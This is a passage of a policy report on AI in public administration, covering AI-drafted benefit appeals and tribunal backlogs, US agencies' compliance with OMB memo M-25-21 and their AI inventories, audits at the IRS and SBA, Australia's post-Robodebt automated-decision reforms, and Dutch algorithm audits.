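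If AI were producing mostly hopeless appeals, the reversal rate should fall. It stayed at 60 per cent for social security hearings as a whole. But the appeals that closed in spring 2026 had taken 37 weeks on average, so people had lodged many of them before the surge began, and any effect may not show until 2027. Guy and Tomlinson suggest a quicker test for judicial review, where judges filter out weak claims early. A rise in the share they reject might indicate that more claims lack merit.

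Delays are easier to measure. The social security tribunal had 129,000 open cases at the end of June 2026, 63 per cent more than a year earlier, although a data fault may have inflated the total by about 5,000. At the stage before the tribunal, 71,000 PIP reconsiderations were outstanding in October, along with 88,500 for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). A claimant with an obvious error to correct has to wait with everyone else. AI-generated filings can be longer, less accurate and harder to process, according to The Next Web, so each case may take more time.

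Hardly anyone measures the gains in access. A review of AI in the justice system found that institutions were measuring efficiency but not whether the technology helped people with their legal problems (Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*). Tribunals could ask appellants without lawyers whether they had used AI, then compare the results of those who had with those who hadn't.

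The housing agency could save everyone time by listing the figures it used on a short form, where claimants can mark the one that is wrong. The claimant would mark the income of 2,400 and write "includes 900 back pay". A reviewer could check this note against the payslip in a few minutes, whether or not a chatbot had helped the claimant write it.

### AI on the reviewer's side

Reviewers with growing queues also have good reason to want AI, and Nevada's referees already work from AI drafts. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the one Carney sat on, says it doesn't use AI to decide reviews and doesn't intend to. It permits some AI in support work, and in June 2026 it disclosed that staff were trialling Microsoft Copilot (APS AI Tracker's *Administrative Review Tribunal*). In August its president signed a practice direction on when people must verify, explain or disclose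 their use of generative AI in its proceedings (Administrative Review Tribunal's *New Generative AI Practice Direction available* (2026)).

Keeping AI out of the decision may not be enough. A support tool that summarised the evidence for a tribunal member would be helping to assemble the file, which is where the housing agent made its mistake. Using AI to sort the queue of appeals is safer. Software could look for appeals where the payslip has an irregular payment and send them first to an experienced reviewer, who would read the original documents.

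The worst arrangement would be for internal reviewers to rely on the same model that made the error. If the model misread back pay again and the reviewers accepted its reading, all 160 back-pay appeals would fail, including the 144 that would otherwise have succeeded, and the pattern alert would never go off. The reversal rate would fall from 31 to 28 per cent, which the agency could mistake for an improvement.

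## How far do systems in use meet the rules written for them?

Federal agencies in the United States had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards in place for their riskiest AI or stop using it. Some met the deadline, some missed it, and some avoided it by reclassifying their AI as less risky. The published figures don't separate agents from other kinds of AI.

### What the American rules require

The rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. They apply to high-impact uses and set seven minimum practices. The agency must:

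1. Test the AI before putting it into service, in a way that reflects real conditions.
2. Write an impact assessment and have it reviewed by somebody in the agency who didn't help develop the system.
3. Monitor the AI for harm and for changes in performance.
4. Train the staff who use it.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
6. Give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
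7. Let users and the public comment.

An agency must stop any high-impact use of AI that doesn't comply, with two exceptions. A small, short pilot is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, and that officer can waive a required practice that would increase risk or seriously impede critical work.

Testing could have prevented the housing refusal if the test claims had included one with back pay. But an agency could follow all seven practices without keeping a log that shows where a decision went wrong. Under the memo, monitoring has to be traceable only "where possible". In August 2026 the National Archives issued guidance that using AI does not automatically create a federal record (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). Each agency therefore has to work out whether it must keep an agent's log.

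The memo also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It would not have covered Robodebt's averaging formula, which harmed more people than most of the AI covered by the memo is ever likely to harm.

### What happened at the deadline

For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked their inventories.

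| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance; had paused or discontinued anything that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed monitoring in progress and no completed independent review |
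| State | Retired one use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one use as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Relabelled two deployed uses as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | No updated inventory |

The deadline had some effect, since Labor and Veterans Affairs withdrew tools. But most of this evidence is self-reported by agencies, and the NASA entry shows how far a spokesperson's assurance can differ from the agency's own inventory.

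Homeland Security published its update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had by then filled in most of the missing safeguard information. It had also moved a licence plate reader, in use since September 2025, back to the pilot stage and deleted the safeguard entries for it. The new inventory showed that immigration officers had been using a translation tool in interviews since June 2025, although the previous inventory had listed it as in development.

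A blank entry in April doesn't prove that a safeguard was missing, because the department could have done the work and published it late. But FedScoop found from the department's own inventory that immigration agents were already using one tool in January while its impact assessment was incomplete. They use the tool, an app called Mobile Fortify, to photograph people and identify them by their faces. This didn't breach the April deadline, but an assessment is supposed to come before a tool goes into service.

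Agencies had had plenty of warning, since similar rules dated from March 2024. The first deadline under those rules had also slipped. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* reports that 206 of 227 uses affecting rights or safety received extensions of up to a year.

### How many uses have an appeal process

OMB asks agencies whether people have an established way to appeal an AI system's outcome. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside register rebuilt from OMB's data file in August 2026, counts the answers for all 445 high-impact uses.

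| Answer | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 16 | 4% |
| In progress | 78 | 18% |
| Not applicable | 34 | 8% |
| Not stated | 317 | 71% |

Some of the other 429 uses may still offer an appeal. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies have to answer this question only for fully deployed high-impact uses, so they may leave it blank for a pilot.

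The count also seems to leave out what Veterans Affairs added in April. It covers only 128 answers of any kind about appeals, and at least 85 of those come from Homeland Security and Justice, judging by the rows in a companion register, *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*. That leaves at most 43 for all other agencies, fewer than the 90 uses for which Veterans Affairs filled in its fields. The true number of established appeal processes may therefore be well above 16, unless the department mostly answered "in progress" or "not applicable".

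Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) covers only deployed uses, for which agencies must report safeguards. More than 85 per cent of the high-impact deployed uses lacked some of the required information. This is stronger evidence that agencies failed to report than a count that includes uses exempt from the requirement, though it is based on the 2025 inventories and may miss the April updates.

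Even a completed answer can be hard to interpret. The Social Security Administration reports an established appeal process for a model used in quick disability decisions, but answered "not applicable" for a tool that helps staff assess whether a disabled person could work. A person refused disability benefit can appeal whether or not software helped with the refusal, so the second answer may only mean that nobody can appeal against the tool separately. An appeal against the refusal would be enough if the reviewer could see what the tool had contributed to the file.

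The same agency answered that the law rules out an appeal against its online identity checks, which ID.me carries out. This could be more serious, because someone the check wrongly rejects may not reach a decision they could challenge.

### When an agency decides the rules don't apply

Under the memo, some kinds of AI use are presumed high-impact, including ruling on benefit claims and detecting fraud in government services. An agency can override the presumption if it finds that the AI's output isn't a principal basis for the decision. Agencies overrode it for 110 uses in the 2025 inventory. Homeland Security reported 46 such uses among its active systems, according to MeriTalk.

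Most uses labelled risky under the old rules were labelled high-impact under the new ones. Brookings matched entries from the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 175 that were and 32 that were not. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

Some relabelling is reasonable. The Energy Department's two downgrades were of Microsoft's Copilot office assistants at a national laboratory, and it is hard to see why they had the label. Homeland Security's downgrade of an app that verifies travellers' identities is harder to defend. FedScoop reports that the department gave no reason and erased the safeguard entries. The memo tells agencies to publish a justification for each such determination, as far as the law allows. OMB's data file lists an established appeal process for what appears to be the same identity app, so it is probably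 one of the 16.

In August the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that most AI used in hiring isn't high-impact, even if it helps to evaluate applicants. OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the AI's work, the official's review justifies the decision, and the AI's output generally isn't the principal basis for it (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026).

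By that standard the housing agent is high-impact, because the official approved its draft without opening the payslip. But the agency could learn that the payslip went unopened only from its log, which the memo doesn't require it to keep. Without the log, managers could sincerely report that every refusal had an independent review, citing the manual's instruction to open the payslip.

The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would cover agents that assemble files, but also a search tool that an official used once to find a regulation, so minor uses would need lighter duties.

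An agent that assembles files could also be hard to find in the inventory. Agencies may report common commercial AI uses collectively unless the use is high-impact. These common uses include summarising long reports, writing first drafts and searching agency information, which make up most of the housing agent's tasks. An agency that decided its agent wasn't high-impact might mention it only in a general list of office software.

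### What inspectors found in the files

Inspectors can ask for documents that never appear in a public inventory. In September 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration published an audit of how the IRS checks the data behind its high-impact AI. According to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026), the inspectors looked at the impact assessments for five uses. One had documents describing how staff had tested the data, and the other four had no testing documents.

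IRS managers said that staff had completed the checks but that documenting them had not been a priority. That may be true, and the audit doesn't show that the data was bad, but without records an auditor can't tell whether the checks were thorough. Five cases are also too few to estimate what share of all high-impact uses lack testing documents. Even if the inspectors had picked them at random, the share could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 99 per cent.

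The IRS agreed with the recommendation to standardise and document its data checks, and said it had already done so. It also said it would complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026. This suggests that some of those uses were running without a finished assessment after the April deadline. If so, the memo required the IRS to stop using them.

The IRS's written policy is fairly careful. Under its internal manual (IRS, 2026), the manager accountable for a tool's results decides whether it is high-impact. If the manager wants to override the presumption that it is, a team of experts reviews the reasons and a senior board makes the final decision. This is a sensible check on managers who want to start using a tool quickly, but it depends on the manager first recognising that the presumption applies. The agent that builds fraud cases, described in the second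 section, is still a pilot, so the IRS could certify it to run without some of the practices.

The Small Business Administration left a pilot for detecting pandemic loan fraud out of its inventory. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that managers said the pilot wasn't high-impact, even though it might flag loans as fraudulent, and that the inspector general disagreed. The inspector general has the better argument, because fraud detection is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies such uses. The agency could perhaps have exempted the pilot from the minimum practices, but would still have had to include it in the inventory.

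### Australia's slow response to Robodebt

In July 2023, the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions by government. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would explain their use of automation in plain language, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025.

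In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing rules for automated decision-making, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Three years after the rules were recommended, the government had promised to write them but had not introduced them.

In November 2025 the health department made it compulsory to use software that sets older people's level of home care funding. Assessors collected the facts but couldn't override the result, even when they could see that a person's health had declined. The department received 834 requests for internal review, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation. The housing official, by contrast, could change the decision but didn't know the relevant fact.

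The 834 requests don't show how many assessments were wrong, for the reasons given in the previous section. Partly because of them, the Senate passed a bill that would let assessors override the software. A later fix covers only results that are "clearly incorrect", according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). On 7 September, Chaney introduced a bill that would apply to the whole federal government. It would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, let humans override high-risk ones, and give people a right to a fast review. It is a private member's bill, and these seldom become law without the government's support.

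A 2026 government bill would also extend automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme to "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, argues that this would make automated decisions harder to review. If the bill passes before the general framework exists, the scheme could begin automating judgments under weaker safeguards than the Attorney-General later recommends.

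Disclosure has been poor too. In the OAIC check described in the first section, only four of the 23 authorised agencies said that they automated decisions. Another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and none published guidelines or policies on its use. The other ten may have the authority to automate decisions without using it, but a citizen cannot tell from their websites.

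From 10 December 2026, changes to Australia's Privacy Act will require agencies and larger companies to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions they make using computer programs, and the kinds of personal information involved, if those decisions could significantly affect people. The duty also applies if a human decides but the program does something "substantially and directly related" to the decision, which would probably include the housing agent's draft. Because the law refers to any computer program, it would also cover a formula like Robodebt's. The law is broader than the American memo in both respects.

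The duty requires much less, however. The housing claimant could learn from the policy that the agency uses software to assess income, but the refusal notice wouldn't have to mention the software. The agency also doesn't have to log what the software did or give anyone a new right of review.

### What the Dutch auditors found inside nine algorithms

National auditors sometimes examine individual systems instead of inventories. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit published a review of nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies used in work affecting citizens or businesses. It tested each against its 2021 framework, which covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and computer security, and includes ethical questions in all four areas.

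Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The other six had weaknesses that created risks such as bias, unauthorised access or poor control over how the algorithm performed. The three successes show that ordinary public bodies can meet a demanding standard.

The nine algorithms were hand-picked, so the results can't be generalised to the whole government. The auditors examined how each body controlled its algorithm but didn't reassess citizens' cases, so an algorithm could have passed and still made mistakes. But this kind of audit reveals far more than a questionnaire, because the auditors check the evidence themselves.

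The Court carried out a wider survey in October 2024, covering 70 government organisations. They reported 433 AI systems, of which only about 5 per cent were in the public algorithm register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. They answered voluntarily, so the survey had the same weakness as the American inventories. It also didn't establish whether the six algorithms that failed in 2022 had improved.

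### Designs for agents remain almost untested

The American and Dutch rules mostly require documents about a system. The logging and registry designs described earlier would let an auditor examine individual decisions made with an agent, but researchers have tried them on very few such decisions.

| Design | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|
| Record of the options an agent rejected (Chernov) | Ten decisions about software settings |
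| Log of every tool call (Nian and colleagues) | The researchers' own tools, never a complete system |
| Second log kept by independent software (Dai and colleagues) | 66 alterations and 84 unaltered logs from coding tasks |
| Comparison of records from several systems (Zhao) | Records invented for teaching |
| List of documents the agent excluded (Niu) | Nothing yet |
| Identifiers and delegation tokens for agents (Chan and colleagues, South and colleagues) | No government decisions |

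None of this work reports a test of these designs on a benefit claim, a permit or a tax case, or describes a public agency using one. A government that wrote one of them into law today would be relying on evidence from programmers' tools.

A trial doesn't need to be large. The housing agency could keep full logs for 1,000 refusals, have reviewers decide those claims again from the original documents, and give the logs of the wrong refusals to an auditor who hasn't seen the reviewers' notes. With an error rate of 10 per cent, the auditor would have about 100 cases to trace. If the auditor found the faulty step in 90 of them, the log would be good enough for most purposes. If the auditor found it in only 40, it should soon become obvious which fields the log is missing.

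### Why agencies fall short

Agencies have lost many of the people who would do the work the rules require. GAO found that cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled employees to support its AI, and that the agency had no plan to identify the skills it needed. Since the start of 2025, the federal government has advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise, according to Brookings. An Agriculture Department official said in October that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He works on computer security and wasn't talking about benefit claims, but a benefits agency with fewer officials would face the same pressure.

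Chief AI officers have to track every high-impact use, certify pilots and approve waivers, and most have limited time to do it. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* found that 89 per cent of publicly announced chief AI officers held the role on top of another job.

Workload can't explain everything, though. Veterans Affairs filled in its fields for 90 deployed uses, while NASA had only one and hadn't finished.

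Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72 per cent of the deployed uses for which agencies said who had developed them. Varoon Mathur, who coordinated the inventory for the White House under the previous administration, said that agencies often don't know what their vendors are doing (Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems*). That is a good explanation for missing details about training data. Agencies have little excuse for missing tests, though, because the memo lets them test a closed system by sending it queries and examining the results. The housing agency, for example, could test its agent on payslips without seeing the vendor's code.

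**Unclear rules.** GAO counted 94 federal AI requirements that applied to or affected the whole government in July 2025. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) found that agencies and vendors struggled to tell when in a purchase they should assess risks. The argument over "principal basis" stems from similarly unclear wording. An agency may misread the phrase in good faith or use it to justify avoiding the safeguards. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) also blames unclear requirements, along with shrinking resources, for what it calls "progress on paper, but gaps in practice".

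The sanctions for breaking the rules are weak. The memo requires an agency to stop using AI that doesn't comply, but the agency itself has to enforce this. FedScoop's reports from April and July mention no penalty for departments that missed the deadline. GAO can recommend changes but can't order them. It made 35 recommendations on AI to 19 agencies in December 2023, and the agencies had carried out four by July 2025.

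Sanctions and definitions probably explain at least the simplest failures to comply better than money does. An agency needs a specialist to test a model for bias, but not to state whether people can appeal. Several agencies updated their inventories within weeks when a deadline approached.

Heavier penalties for bad results could backfire. In the American food-aid programme, where states can lose money over high error rates, some states made their findings look better than they were. It would be safer to penalise missing records, so that an agency could report a poor test result without losing funding. For instance, if a deployed system had no test documents or its appeal field stayed blank for 60 days, OMB could suspend the system's funding until the agency supplied the missing information.

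### Whether the safeguards delay useful services

OPM argues that agencies have been "overly cautious" about AI in hiring, and that failing to adopt it may make hiring slower and worse. Delay does have drawbacks. If the housing agent cut the time officials spend on each claim from half an hour to ten minutes, the agency would save about 333,000 hours a year. Each month of delay would then waste nearly 28,000 hours of work, as much as 16 officials do in a year, and claimants would wait longer for their money.

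The safeguards themselves cause little of the delay if the agency organises them well. Five officials could check 400 test claims by hand in about a week, which is 200 hours of work in total. The long waits are more likely to come from a chief AI officer who has another full-time job, or from a vendor that takes two months to answer a question. An agency can shorten those waits and keep the tests by hiring reviewers and setting deadlines in its contracts.

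There is little evidence on how much time it takes to comply with the rules. Brookings lists the main obstacles to federal AI as staff shortages, a risk-averse culture, procurement and funding problems, and low public trust. It recommends more transparency, partly because distrust slows adoption.

The argument about delay is strongest against duties that produce paperwork without finding errors, such as a long impact assessment for a tool that books meeting rooms. It is much weaker against testing an agent that handles a million claims. Without a test, the agent would wrongly refuse about 170 people in the first month because of the back-pay fault, and the agency would then have to find and pay them.
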